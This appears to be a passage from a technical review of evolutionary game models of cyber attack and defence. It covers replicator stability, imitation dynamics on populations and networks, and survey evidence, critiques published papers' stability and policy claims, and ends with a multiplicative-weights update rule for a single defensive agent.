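The circling is a consequence of the structure of the game. In any game between two populations with two actions each, the equations have the form

x′ = x(1 − x)·g(y)

y′ = y(1 − y)·h(x)

Here g is the gain from defending and h is the gain from attacking. Defenders and attackers meet only each other, so g depends only on y and h only on x. The top-left entry of the Jacobian is (1 − 2x)·g(y), and the bottom-right entry is (1 − 2y)·h(x). At a mixed rest point, g and h are both zero, so both entries are zero and so is the trace.

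Since the eigenvalues add up to the trace, one must be the negative of the other. They cannot both have negative real parts, which leaves three cases:

- The eigenvalues are real and nonzero. One is positive, so the point is a saddle.
- The eigenvalues are imaginary. A conserved quantity like V then keeps the shares on closed loops, so they never approach the point.
- Both eigenvalues are zero. In that case g or h is zero everywhere, so one population never moves and cannot return after a push.

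A mixed rest point is therefore never asymptotically stable, whatever the payoffs.

The mixed point of the bistable game from the previous section, x = 1/2, y = 5/14, is a saddle, with eigenvalues of about 0.028 and −0.028. Unless the shares start exactly on the one path that leads into this point, the populations end up either with everybody defending and nobody attacking, or with nobody defending and everybody attacking.

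Hofbauer and Sigmund show more generally that, with any number of actions on each side, a rest point is asymptotically stable only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that each side's strategy is its only best response to the other's. A mixed strategy can't meet that condition, because every action in the mix has the same expected payoff. The result holds because, if their speed is suitably rescaled, the shares move like an incompressible fluid, which can't converge to a point.

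With three or more actions on each side, even the closed loops usually disappear. Hofbauer shows that in most such games, a mixed point with purely imaginary eigenvalues is unstable. The drift away is slow, so a short simulation can make the point look stable. Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, possibly after rescaling the payoffs, are an exception. In these games, shares that start near their mixed points stay near them.

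### Selten's result on contests between different roles

A similar conclusion can be reached without modelling how strategies change over time. *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten, 1988, reprinted from 1980) studies contests in which opponents have roles such as owner and intruder. It proves that if two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure, even if an animal knows its opponent's role only imperfectly. Attackers and defenders meet this condition because their roles always differ.

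The University of Helsinki's lecture note *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)* gives a short proof that a mixed strategy cannot be evolutionarily stable in a game between attackers and defenders. Suppose that every defender defends with probability 5/6. This can be an equilibrium only if defending and not defending have equal payoffs, so a newcomer who always defends does as well as everyone else. Under Maynard Smith and Price's definition, the resident strategy would still be stable if it did better against newcomers than they did against each other. But defenders never play each other, so this condition cannot be met, and selection does not remove the newcomer.

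Together, Selten's theorem and the zero-trace argument show that replicator dynamics will not bring defenders to a stable mixture of actions, contrary to a claim made repeatedly in work on cyber defence. The theorem is about whether a mixture can resist newcomers, and the zero-trace argument is about how the mixture changes under the replicator equation.

### Published claims of a stable mixed defence

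*Attack–Defense Confrontation Analysis and Optimal Defense Strategy Selection* (Jin, Zhao and Yuan, 2024) studies attackers who feed false data into an electricity market. Each side chooses between two strategies, and the paper reports a "stable solution" with a probability of 0.51 for the attacker and 0.59 for the defender. The simulations in the same passage contradict this. If the attacker's probability starts above 0.51, the defender's goes to 1, and if it starts below, the defender's goes to 0. The attacker's probability responds to the 0.59 threshold in the same way.

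Both sides move away from the mixed point, so it is a saddle. An earlier part of the paper notes that a small shift at these values leads to large changes. If an operator adopted 0.59 as a target, any disturbance would tend to grow. The thresholds show which way each side moves at first, but they don't fully determine the outcome. When both sides adjust together, the boundary between the two outcomes is a curve through the saddle.

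*Multi-Player Evolutionary Game of Network Attack and Defense Based on System Dynamics* (2021) models one defender and two attackers, who share the proceeds when both succeed. It compares fixed fines with dynamic ones and concludes that dynamic fines stabilise the game for any starting values. Its stability test is too lenient because it accepts any rest point whose eigenvalues have no positive real parts. That includes centres, near which the strategy shares never settle.

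The distinction matters for the paper's five partly mixed rest points, where two players randomise and the third sticks to one action. Under fixed fines, no player's gain depends on that player's own probability, so the two who randomise contribute a pair of eigenvalues that add up to zero. None of the five points can therefore be asymptotically stable.

The conclusion about dynamic fines may still be right. The proof that the trace is zero assumes that an attacker's gain doesn't depend on what other attackers do, and a fine that rises with the attack share breaks that assumption. Suppose each attack in the numerical game carries an expected fine equal to the attack share, y. The gain from attacking becomes 4 − 4.8x − y, and the trace at the mixed point becomes −0.19. The eigenvalues are about −0.09 ± 1.1i, so the shares spiral inwards and their distance from the mixed point halves every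 7.4 units of time.

This fine stabilises the game but leaves the attack share at the rest point at 1/4, because that share depends only on the defenders' payoffs. The defence share falls from 83% to 78%, because it takes less defence to deter attackers who face a fine.

Other departures from the basic equation can have the same stabilising effect. Hofbauer notes that random switching between strategies and anticipation of the opponent's next move both generally move the eigenvalues towards negative real parts. Exploration by a learning agent works similarly. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) confirms that mixed points in ordinary two-population games are always centres or saddles. It also conjectures, after a numerical search found no counterexample, that certain mixed points are stable in games whose payoffs are too complex for two ordinary tables. A claim that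 a mixture is stable is therefore credible only with an explanation of which feature of the model makes the trace negative.

### Where 100,000 random games settle

Bashir and colleagues apply the replicator equation to their attack-defence game and test each corner with the Jacobian. Without penalties, the conditions for stability are:

| Stable corner | Condition on defenders | Condition on attackers |
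|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | b_d < c_d | b_a < c_a |
| No defence, attack | c_d > v(b_d + w) | c_a < b_a |
| Defence, no attack | c_d < b_d | c_a > b_a(1 − v) |
| Defence, attack | c_d < v(b_d + w) | c_a < b_a(1 − v) |

The third row corrects the sign error mentioned earlier. The paper's own eigenvalue for that corner, b_a − c_a − b_a·v, is negative when c_a exceeds b_a(1 − v).

Exactly one rest point was stable in 98.4% of the 100,000 sampled games, and two were stable in the other 1.6%. The most common stable outcome was universal defence with universal attack, which was stable in 39.8% of games, followed by universal defence without attacks and then attack without defence.

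Bashir and colleagues also found a mixed rest point in some games. They call it potentially stable but report that its eigenvalues never both had negative real parts, and they relied on simulation because the formulas looked too complicated. The zero-trace argument shows without simulation that every mixed point in the sample must be a saddle, since their parameter limits exclude cyclic games. The eigenvalues they print for one example, 0.0415 and −0.0415, have that form. Such a saddle occurs when two opposite corners are stable, so the games with mixed points should be the same 1.6% that have two stable corners.

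The outcome changed with the blocking probability v. Attack without defence was most common at about v = 0.1 and rare above 0.5. Universal defence with universal attack peaked at about 0.5. Defence without attack became more common until v reached about 0.9, then declined. Bashir and colleagues attribute the decline to the high cost of perfect defence, but the model's parameter limits do not tie c_d to v. The condition c_a > b_a(1 − v) becomes easier to satisfy as v rises and always holds at v = 1. The decline must therefore come from how the games were sampled or counted.

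They recommend moderate values of v because "defence, attack" is most often stable there. But they treat a stable outcome as a good one, even though every attacker is active in that state. In one of their examples, when every defender defends, the two sides' payoffs add up to −0.56 if every attacker attacks and 0.59 if none do. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* likewise finds that more effective defence shifts finite populations away from attack.

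### What fines on attackers do

With expected fines of 0.1 for both successful and failed attacks, defence without attack became the most common stable outcome. It remained so with fines of 0.5, while universal defence with universal attack fell to third. Equal fines have the same effect as a higher attack cost, because the attacker pays the same amount whether or not the attack succeeds.

That result depends on the benefit that defenders in this model receive in peacetime. They still profit from defending once fines have driven attackers away, so the peaceful state lasts. The numerical game has no such benefit. Its payoffs are ten times larger, so the equivalent fine is 1 instead of 0.1. That fine changes the gain from attacking to 3 − 4.8x, which lowers the defence share at the mixed point from 83% to 62.5%. The attack share at that point stays at 25%, and the shares keep circling.

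A fine of 0.5 corresponds to 5, which makes attacks unprofitable even against open systems. Attackers then leave permanently and defenders stop defending. Bashir and colleagues never found this state in 100,000 games, but here it is the only stable one. To know whether a moderate fine will reduce attacks, a policymaker therefore first has to find out whether organisations keep up their defences when attacks become rare.

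### The comparison with incident data

Bashir and colleagues compare their results with attacks reported between 2014 and 2020. Besides the link between better prevention and fewer successful attacks, they note that small organisations report more attacks than large ones, and attribute this to the cost of defence. They also note that organisations with low or medium use of digital technology report more attacks than highly digital ones, and attribute this to the low cost of attacking them.

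These patterns match the direction of the effects in the model, but they don't test its dynamics. The replicator equation predicts how shares change over time, but the data only show differences between kinds of organisation, and Bashir and colleagues don't fit the equation to a sequence of observations. The patterns could also have simpler explanations. For example, small firms outnumber large ones, so they could receive more attacks in total even if attackers chose targets at random.

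Measuring both shares in the same population for several years could distinguish the two models, which the existing comparison cannot do. In a cyclic game, attacks should peak first and defence about a quarter of a cycle later, while attacks are falling. In the games that Bashir and colleagues sampled, both shares should eventually settle at a corner.

### Stability with a regulator

*A Three-Party Evolutionary Game Model and Stability Analysis for Network Defense Strategy* applies the same test to attackers, defenders and a system administrator. With three shares, the Jacobian has three rows and three eigenvalues, all of which must have negative real parts. The analysis identifies three stable corners:

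| Stable outcome | What makes it stable |
|---|---|
| Strong attack, strong defence, lenient supervision | A strong attack pays even against strong defence; strong defence costs less than the losses it prevents; strict supervision costs the administrator more than it brings in |
| Weak attack, strong defence, strict supervision | A strong attack costs more than it gains; fines, rewards and avoided losses cover the cost of strong defence; strict supervision pays |
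| Strong attack, strong defence, strict supervision | A strong attack still pays; fines, rewards and avoided losses cover the cost of strong defence; strict supervision pays |

Strong defence appears in all three, and the paper concludes that it is the best strategy in each. That conclusion depends partly on which cases the paper examines. Under the paper's payoffs, weak defence with strict supervision is also stable if strong defence costs more than the fines, rewards and avoided losses combined, which would reverse the conclusion.

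The simulations start from 125 combinations of shares for each set of payoffs, and every run ends at the predicted corner. This checks the algebra but provides no evidence about real attackers or regulators. The paper doesn't miss a stable mixture by testing only corners, because Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the result on strict equilibria extends to any number of players. But it could miss payoffs for which no corner is stable and the three shares keep moving.

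The policy advice has a more serious problem. The paper suggests that regulators use the condition for weak attacks to calculate the smallest fine that would deter a strong one. Against strong defence, that condition compares the cost of a strong attack with its chance of success multiplied by the value of the target. The fine doesn't appear in it, because weak attackers pay the same fine as strong ones. A regulator could deter strong attacks by making them costlier or less likely to succeed. It could also fine them more heavily than weak ones, but modelling that would require a different payoff table.

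## Defenders who imitate one another, in small groups and on networks

The replicator equation describes populations so large that chance averages out. In a sector with a hundred water companies, each decision to copy another firm's strategy shifts the mix of strategies by a percentage point, and a run of unlucky decisions can eliminate a strategy with a high payoff. Models of small populations therefore track each act of copying and calculate the probability of each outcome.

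### The Fermi rule

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, studied a process that they call pairwise comparison. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a learner at random.
2. Pick a role model at random from the same population.
3. Compare their average payoffs, f_learner and f_model.
4. Let the learner copy the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−κ(f_model − f_learner))).

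In an attack-defence game, defenders copy defenders and attackers copy attackers. The formula in the last step is the Fermi function, which comes from statistical physics, and κ is the selection intensity. If the two payoffs are equal, the learner copies with probability 1/2. If the role model earns 1 more, the probability is 0.525 at κ = 0.1, 0.73 at κ = 1 and 0.99995 at κ = 10. At κ = 0, the learner ignores payoffs and copies with probability 1/2. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes the opposite limit, that of large κ, in which a learner always copies a better earner and never a worse one. Only the product of κ and the payoff gap affects the probability, so a value of κ is hard to interpret without the scale of the payoffs.

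*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* prints this formula with the sign of the payoff difference reversed, which would make learners favour imitating those with lower payoffs. The transition probabilities that follow have the correct sign.

In a very large population with small κ, pairwise comparison reduces to the replicator equation, apart from its speed, but random noise remains in a finite population. In the numerical game, the replicator shares follow closed loops and nothing pulls them back to a particular loop, so noise moves them from one loop to another until a strategy dies out. Imitation can't revive it, because nobody is left to copy. Modellers therefore add mutation, a small probability that a player tries a strategy at random, as *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) explains.

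### How one attacker takes over

The fixation probability is the chance that a new strategy used by a single player spreads to the whole population. The earlier example in which attacking and defending are both dominant comes from the 2026 paper by Bashir and colleagues on unequal access to AI, which also specifies 100 attackers and κ = 0.1. With b_a = 0.90, c_a = 0.41 and v = 0.26, when every defender defends, an attacker's payoff is 0.256 for attacking and 0 for staying away.

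Suppose that one of the 100 starts to attack. When an attacker and a non-attacker compare payoffs, the non-attacker copies with probability 0.506 and the attacker copies with probability 0.494. Whatever the current number of attackers, a decrease by one is therefore r = e^(−0.0256) = 0.975 times as likely as an increase by one. Under these conditions, the fixation probability is

(1 − r)/(1 − r^100) = 0.027

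If payoffs had no influence, each of the 100 players' strategies would be equally likely to spread through the group, so a newcomer's chance would be 0.01. The advantage nearly triples that chance, but 97% of such newcomers still disappear, most of them early, because each comparison is close to a coin toss.

A lone non-attacker among 99 attackers takes over with probability 0.0022, so the switch to attacking is about 13 times as likely as the switch back. This ratio is far larger with 1,000 players, because a lone attacker's chance of taking over barely changes, at 0.025, while a lone non-attacker's falls to about 2 in 10 trillion.

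### The four-state chain

The next simplification, the rare-mutation approximation, assumes that players try new strategies so rarely that each one either takes over its population or disappears before the next appears. Each population is then almost always uniform, which leaves four states: all attackers attack or all stay away, and all defenders defend or none do. At each step, a new strategy appears among either the attackers or the defenders, with equal probability, and takes over with its fixation probability. The next state depends only on the current one, so the process is a Markov chain.

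The same calculation for each of the example's payoff gaps gives these fixation probabilities:

| Switch | Payoff gain | Probability | Probability of the reverse switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start attacking defended systems | 0.256 | 0.027 | 0.0022 |
| Start attacking open systems | 0.49 | 0.048 | 0.0004 |
| Start defending under attack | 0.260 | 0.028 | 0.0021 |
| Start defending when nobody attacks | 0.59 | 0.057 | 0.0002 |

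The stationary distribution gives the fraction of time that the chain spends in each state over the long run. Here it is 87% for universal attack with universal defence, 7% for defence without attack, 7% for attack without defence, and 0.03% for neither. The 87% is a share of time, not the share of defenders who defend at any given moment.

Under the replicator equation, universal attack with universal defence is the only stable state of this game. The two methods therefore give the same main outcome, but their results differ for the numerical game. With 100 players on each side and κ = 0.1, attackers start attacking open systems with probability 0.33, and defenders respond with probability 0.45. Attackers then retreat with probability only 0.077, because they lose just 0.8 by attacking a defended system. Defenders drop their defences with probability 0.18, and the cycle starts again.

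The chain spends more time in states that are hard to leave. All attackers attack and all defenders defend 55% of the time, only defenders are active 23% of the time, neither group is active 13% of the time, and only attackers are active 9% of the time. Attackers are therefore active 64% of the time, compared with an average of 25% under the replicator equation. The payoffs are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how players adjust. A planner would need to know whether organisations experiment rarely or all the time before using either figure.

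### Thresholds for a secure outcome

Bashir and colleagues varied one parameter of their example at a time and also drew 10,000 random games. They conclude that universal defence without attacks dominates when v and w are above about 0.5, b_d is above about 0.6, c_a is above 0.4, c_d is below 0.3 and b_a is below 0.6. Together, these conditions are sufficient, because an attack on a defended system then loses at least 0.1 and defending has a net benefit even without attacks.

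The paper also reports that an asset value w above 0.5, or a low defence cost c_d, is enough on its own to end attacks. This contradicts the paper's own model, in which neither w nor c_d appears in the attacker's payoffs. In the example above, w is already 0.98, and attackers are active 93% of the time. In random games, w could have an indirect effect because the parameter table caps the cost of attacking at w, so games with higher asset values also tend to have higher attack costs.

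The blocking probability v directly affects attackers. In the example, attacking is no longer worthwhile when v exceeds 1 − 0.41/0.90, or about 0.54, which agrees with the paper's finding that attacks disappear above about 0.55.

### When strong defence costs slightly too much

The main model in the paper replaces "defend" and "do not defend" with high and low defence. High defence stands for advanced AI tools such as automated patching, which small firms often cannot afford, and low defence for basic public tools. High defence costs 0.41 and blocks 82% of attacks, while low defence costs 0.20 and blocks 75%. With the paper's other values, the payoffs are:

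| | High defence | Low defence |
|---|---|---|
| Defender under attack | 0.165 | 0.188 |
| Defender when nobody attacks | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Attacker, per attack | −0.508 | 0.30 |

Low defence gives defenders a slightly higher payoff in both situations, so they gradually adopt it, and attacking them becomes profitable. Each defender's payoff is then 0.188. If all defenders chose high defence and attackers stopped attacking, each defender's payoff would be 0.34, but a defender who switches alone loses 0.022.

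High defence deters attackers in this example mainly because of the assumed costs, which are 0.85 for attacking a well-defended system and 0.10 for attacking a poorly defended one. If both cost 0.10, an attack on a well-defended system would earn 0.242 and attackers would have no reason to stop. The difference between blocking 75% and 82% of attacks is too small to deter them alone.

### Committed defenders and subsidies

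Bashir and colleagues then add committed defenders, who always use high defence and never copy anyone. These represent government agencies, security vendors and regulated providers. With them present, high defence cannot die out, and ordinary defenders keep encountering it and sometimes copy it.

When κ is moderate to strong, three committed defenders in a population of 100 are enough to make high defence common. The secure state, in which defenders use high defence and attackers stay away, is harder to maintain. With few committed defenders, it becomes more frequent as κ first rises from zero, but as κ rises further, low defence and attack replace it, because learners respond more strongly to payoffs and high defence earns less. Without subsidies, the secure state holds at every κ only when almost all defenders are committed.

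The proposed remedy is a subsidy that pays the full 0.41 for each committed defender. Six subsidised defenders out of 100 are then enough for the secure state to dominate. The model averages the subsidy over all 100 defenders and adds it to the payoff that learners associate with high defence. Six subsidies add 6 × 0.41/100 = 0.0246, which just exceeds the disadvantage of 0.0221 under attack, while five would add only 0.0205. The paper's policy summary gives the threshold as more than one subsidised defender, which is too low for its own example.

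However, ordinary defenders who switch to high defence do not receive the subsidy. They copy users of high defence because those users earn more on average, and then pay the full 0.41 themselves. The result therefore depends on learners not noticing who receives the subsidy. A firm that worked out its own costs would stay with low defence, however many other firms the government subsidised. Subsidising every defender by a little over 0.022 would remove this problem at about the same total cost.

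The paper tests the scheme on 10,000 random games at κ = 1, with a filter that requires attacks on high defence to pay less than attacks on low defence. This requirement favours the mechanism under test. The averages are:

| Committed defenders | Frequency of attack | Use of high defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 0.583 | 0.134 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.806 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.362 | 1.000 | 0.091 |
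| 6, with subsidy | 0.360 | 0.998 | 0.088 |

Six subsidised defenders achieve as much as full commitment, and successful attacks fall by about a third. Attempted attacks fall by only 8%, so most of the improvement comes from blocking attacks rather than deterring them.

With ten committed defenders, the average defender earns 0.274 without the subsidy and 0.315 with it. The entire gain of 0.041 is the subsidy itself, ten payments of 0.41 spread over 100 defenders, and the calculation doesn't subtract the cost to whoever funds it. With no committed defenders, the average is 0.264, so adding ten unsubsidised ones raises defenders' average welfare by only 0.010.

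Attackers' average payoff falls from 0.011 to about −0.19, which the paper counts as a security gain. Because an attacker who stays away earns 0, the average can fall to −0.19 only if attackers spend at least 37% of the time attacking targets with high defence, losing 0.508 each time. Real criminals would probably give up sooner, but the attackers in the model persist because weak selection lets them keep copying others whose payoffs are negative.

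Bashir and colleagues conclude that subsidising defenders works better than penalising attackers. Their model has no penalties, so it cannot support that comparison. In their own parameter tests, raising the cost of attacking reduced attacks. When they included fines in their 2025 paper, they found that the fines had a large effect.

### Defenders on a lattice

The models so far assume that every agent is equally likely to meet every other agent. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* compares such a well-mixed population with a lattice, a grid on which each agent interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. Each agent can attack its neighbours, defend itself, do both or do neither. It adds up its payoffs from all four neighbours, then picks one neighbour at random and applies the Fermi rule with κ = 0.1.

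As before, an attack on a defended agent is no longer worthwhile when v > 1 − c_a/b_a, so the study varied v and c_a together. As defence improved or the cost of attacking rose, the frequencies of the four strategies changed gradually in the well-mixed population but abruptly on the lattice. Agents who defend without attacking also dominated across a much wider range of values on the lattice. Agents who attack without defending survived only where the cost of attacking was low and defence was weak.

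The proposed cause is network reciprocity, an effect known from research on cooperation. Agents copy their neighbours, so those with the same strategy end up next to each other and bear the effects of that strategy themselves. In one of the paper's examples (w = 1, b_a = 0.7, c_a = 0.4, b_d = 0.8, c_d = 0.3 and v = 0.5), a peaceful defender with four neighbours like itself earns 1.0 per round. Among neighbours of their own kind, an agent that attacks and defends earns −0.9, and one that attacks without defending earns −1.4. Attackers in a well-mixed population spread the harm over everyone, whereas on a lattice much of it falls on other attackers, and peaceful defenders expand into their territory. Snapshots of the simulation show clusters of attackers breaking up and shrinking as attacks become more expensive or defence improves.

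The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because the two populations differ in more than their network. The well-mixed population has 100 agents and the lattice has 10,000. With κ = 0.1 and a constant payoff gap of 0.05, a takeover by the better strategy is 1.6 times as likely as the reverse among 100 well-mixed agents. Among 10,000, the ratio is more than 10²¹, so a large well-mixed population would show abrupt transitions too. Lattice agents also add up four payoffs, while well-mixed agents average theirs, and adding has the same effect as a larger κ. Each lattice agent also gets about 30,000 chances to update, and each well-mixed agent about 300. Simulating 10,000 well-mixed agents with as many chances to update each would show how much the network contributes.

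The clusters also depend on the peacetime benefit discussed earlier. A peaceful defender inside a cluster faces no attacks, so its income of 1.0 comes entirely from the reward for defences it doesn't need. Without that reward it would earn −0.6, while a neighbour that dropped its defences would earn 0. Defence would then decay from the inside of each cluster, which undermines the paper's claim that local organisation strengthens security without additional incentives.

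One of the well-mixed results does not follow from the payoffs. In an example with high attack costs and effective defence, the paper reports that the population ends up neither attacking nor defending, because defence is no longer necessary. But with c_d = 0.2 and b_d = 1.2, an agent gains 1.0 by defending even when nobody attacks it.

The lattice also uses the same links for attacks and learning. That might suit rival states with cyber units, but a hospital learns from other hospitals, while the gang that attacks it may be on another continent and suffer none of the consequences. Separating the two kinds of link would remove the penalty that attackers impose on one another, and much of the advantage of peaceful clusters.

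### Malware protection and the shape of the network

Research on computer viruses studied networks earlier, usually without an attacker who adapts. In *A Game Theoretic Model for Network Virus Protection* (2014), Khammassi, Elazouzi and colleagues modelled device owners deciding whether to update their antivirus software, and studied how its price affects the equilibrium. *Decentralized Protection Strategies against SIS Epidemics in Networks* (2014) let each computer choose whether to buy complete protection and proposed an algorithm that converges to an equilibrium. *Evolutionary Poisson Games for Controlling Large Population Behaviors* (2015) applied evolutionary games with a random number of players to the same problem. In all these settings, protecting one machine also shields others, so owners have a reason to let someone else pay.

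*The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid, 2019) combines such a game with the Fermi rule. Protection costs V, and an infection costs a larger amount, I. A virus starts at a random computer and infects every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected ones. After each round, one computer's owner looks at a random neighbour and may copy its choice.

Their first network connects every computer to every other. With 30 computers and V equal to half of I, the equilibrium has 15 protected computers. The copying process spends more time in that state than in any other, and most of the remaining time near it. Protecting 22 or 23 computers would reduce the total cost from 15I at equilibrium to about 13.1I, but the owners of the additional computers would pay more for protection than they individually save.

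The second network is a star, in which a central hub connects to every other computer and the others connect only to the hub. Protecting the hub alone stops the virus from spreading and is an equilibrium. With 20 computers and the same prices, it costs 1.45I in total. Another equilibrium leaves the hub open and protects ten of the outer computers, at a cost of 10I. The copying process almost never reaches the hub-only equilibrium.

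The reason is that owners can only copy what a neighbour already does. If nobody has protection, the hub has no one to copy it from. If the hub and one outer computer have protection, the outer owner could save money by dropping it, but its only neighbour, the hub, is protected too, so it has no one to copy. Only a mutation can produce the best state, and copying easily destroys it. The star spends most of its time in states that aren't equilibria. When mutations are rare, its average cost is at least as high as in the worst equilibrium. Local imitation therefore hurts defenders on the star, although it helped them on the lattice. Real networks have hubs, and *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* leaves more realistic network shapes to future work.

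A central authority could solve the star's problem by protecting the hub, which would make the hub a committed defender in the subsidy model's terms. The position of committed defenders could therefore matter more than their number, an effect that a well-mixed model cannot represent.

*Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics* (2024) models infection and protection as changing at the same time. Protection spreads by the replicator equation, and a healthy agent adopts it when the expected reduction in infection losses exceeds the cost of protection. Agents with more contacts have more reason to protect themselves because their risk is higher. Each agent weighs its own risk instead of looking only at what a neighbour does, which removes the obstacle that kept the star's hub unprotected.

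### Whether people copy better earners

All these imitation models assume that players see what others earn and tend to copy those who earn more. Laboratory experiments have tested this assumption with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, although both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, placed 144 people, mostly students, on grids of 16, where each played 50 rounds with four neighbours. Eighty saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices. Participants who could see earnings were more likely to switch to a neighbour's action when that neighbour earned much more, and the tendency grew with the payoff gap. The Fermi rule predicts this pattern, though the experiment can't rule out an emotional reaction to earning less.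 Cooperation fell from 50% to about 30% in both groups, below the 45–60% the researchers had expected from an earlier theory of networks.

A larger experiment casts doubt on the clusters. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the choices of 400 people, of whom 240 kept the same neighbours throughout and 160 got new ones every round. In simulations of network reciprocity, fixed neighbours raise cooperation, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Participants copied better earners more often, but they also switched spontaneously, even when all four neighbours were doing the same as they were. This broke up clusters before they could grow. When the researchers simulated the copying rules they had fitted to the data, fixed neighbours made no difference to cooperation,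 even in much larger populations.

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, simulated players who always copied the best earner ended up with almost no cooperation or almost complete cooperation, never the intermediate level that real people showed. The lattice study of cyber defence sets its mutation probability at one in 100,000. If security managers experiment nearly as often as the participants in the experiments did, the study's clusters of defenders may not form. The experiments used small groups and a different game, so they cast doubt on the lattice result but do not refute it.

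### What organisations say they respond to

British surveys provide some evidence that real defenders imitate one another. In the first year of a long-running study, 9% of medium-sized businesses had changed their security policies or processes in the previous 12 months because another organisation in their sector had adopted similar measures, according to the UK government's *Medium businesses infographic*. The figure for charities was 14%, according to the government's *Charities infographic*. By the third year, the figure for medium-sized businesses was 13%, according to its *Cyber security longitudinal survey wave infographic summaries*.

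So some organisations do copy their peers, but other influences are more common. The UK government found that, in the first year, feedback from outside consultants had influenced 47% of businesses and 55% of charities. Consultants could produce something like imitation if they carry successful practices from one client to the next. But if they give every client the same advice regardless of results, a practice would spread without anyone comparing payoffs.

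Incidents at other organisations prompted changes at 12% of medium-sized businesses in the first year and 16% in the third. Under the Fermi rule, by contrast, a learner who sees a role model do badly keeps its own strategy.

The fifth round of the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) covered 521 businesses and 273 charities, many of which the survey had followed for several years. Organisations that had suffered an incident with tangible consequences were more likely to improve their adherence to all five controls in Cyber Essentials, a basic security standard. Those with only minor incidents showed no clear change. External information, such as reports of incidents across a sector, motivated 51% of businesses and 41% of charities, although interviews showed that greater awareness did not always lead to action.

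None of these surveys shows that organisations compare payoffs, which would be hard for them to do. A firm can often see which security product a competitor uses, but not how many attacks the product stopped or how much the competitor would have lost without it. If firms copy what they can see and know little about the results, a low κ describes them better than a high one, and chance strongly influences which practices spread.

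The models use the same copying rule and the same κ for attackers, but these experiments and surveys do not cover attackers. Attackers could learn about each other's successes from news reports, such as those of the ransom Caesars paid. They would hear less about failures, so they would overestimate the payoff from attacking. A model could represent this by having attackers compare themselves only with successful attackers, and it would predict more attacks than the models described here.

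Some update rules need no information about others. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* examines aspiration rules, under which a player compares its own payoff with a target and tends to switch strategies when the payoff falls short. An organisation that tightens its security after suffering a damaging breach behaves more as an aspiration rule describes than as the Fermi rule does. Which kind of rule people use, and when, remains an open question.

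## Running an evolutionary rule inside one defensive agent

An agent that guards a single network may have no peers to copy, but it can apply the same mathematics to its own options. It becomes more likely to choose an action when that action's payoff is higher than the agent's current average payoff.

### The update rule

The usual version is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces it to papers by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and Freund and Schapire in 1997. The agent keeps a positive weight for each action, and the step size η controls how strongly one round changes the weights.

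```
weight[a] = 1 for every action a
repeat each round:
    p[a] = weight[a] / (sum of all weights)
    draw an action at random with probabilities p and take it
    observe the round
    work out or estimate the payoff u[a] of every action a
    weight[a] = weight[a] × exp(η × u[a])
```

An action's weight is therefore exp(η × the total payoff it would have earned so far). *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) uses this form of the rule. The agent needs to store only one running total per action. When η is small, each round changes an action's probability by about η × probability × (payoff − average payoff), which is a small step of the replicator equation.

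In the numerical game, defending has a payoff 6 higher than not defending in a round with an attack and 2 lower in a round without one. With η = 0.1, a round with an attack multiplies the odds of defending, x/(1 − x), by e^0.6, or about 1.82, and a round without one multiplies them by e^−0.2, or about 0.82.

| Round | x before | Payoff of defending | Payoff of not defending | Odds after | x after |
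|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.5 | −4 | −10 | 1.82 | 0.646 |
| Quiet | 0.646 | −2 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.599 |

One attacked round moves the agent towards defending as much as three quiet rounds move it away. The agent therefore drifts towards always defending if attacks come in more than a quarter of rounds, and towards never defending if they come in fewer. This is the right threshold, and the agent responds to it without knowing anything about the attacker's payoffs.

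Arora, Hazan and Kale describe a linear variant that multiplies each weight by 1 + ηu instead of exp(ηu). With η = 0.1 and a payoff of −10 for an undefended attack, the multiplier would be 1 − 1 = 0. A single such attack would reduce the weight on leaving the server open to zero, and the agent would never choose that action again. A designer would therefore have to rescale the payoffs before using the linear variant here.

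### The regret guarantee

Regret is the difference between the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight and the agent's own total. In the two rounds above, the agent's expected payoffs are −7 and −1.29, for a total of −8.29. Defending in both rounds would have given a total payoff of −6, so the regret is 2.29.

The replicator equation limits regret for a simple reason. In continuous time, the logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate of η × (the action's payoff − the agent's average payoff). Adding this up over the whole run gives

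regret against action a = (ln final probability − ln initial probability)/η

A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed 0. If the agent starts with K equally likely actions, its regret therefore never exceeds (ln K)/η. With two actions and η = 0.1, the limit is about 6.9, however long the contest lasts.

Discrete rounds add a second term because the agent reacts only after each round is over. If R is the largest payoff gap between two actions in any round, the regret after N rounds is at most

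ln K/η + ηNR²/8

In the numerical game R is 6, so a step size of η = 0.1 limits regret over N rounds to 6.9 + 0.45N. This limit is weak because 0.45 per round is large compared with the equilibrium loss of 2.5. A smaller step gives a lower limit over a long run. For 1,000 rounds the best choice is η = 0.012, which limits regret to 112, or 0.11 per round.

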